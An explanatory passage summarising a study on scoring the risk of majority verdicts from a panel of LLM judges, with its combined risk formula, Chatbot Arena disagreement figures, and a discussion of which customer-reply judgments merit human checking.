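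Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, look for warning signs in a panel of judges. They treat a majority verdict as risky if the panel is close to evenly split, if individual judges are unsure or depart from what the others' verdicts predict, or if verdicts shift when the order of the responses or the judging instructions change. The last two signs can reveal a problem even when most of the panel agrees. Each sign becomes a percentile, $z$, relative to other unlabeled items, and the three combine into one score:

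$$\text{risk} = 1 - \big[(1-z_1)(1-z_2)(1-z_3)\big]^{1/3}$$

On Chatbot Arena data, the majority vote of a 17-judge panel disagreed with the human vote on 34.3% of items. In the half with the lowest risk scores, it disagreed on 19.5%. Replacing the risk scores with the best of four simpler uncertainty measures gave 22.2%, so most of the reduction didn't require the full method.

These figures imply that the panel disagreed with voters on about 49% of the riskier half, no better than a coin toss. People would probably disagree with each other on many of those pairs too, which weakens the case for sending them all to people. An employee's choice between two equally good apologies matters little, however uncertain the judge is. The shop would gain more by having employees check replies where the judge's verdict about the delivery date changes from run to run, because a mistake there could mean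 a false promise to a customer.
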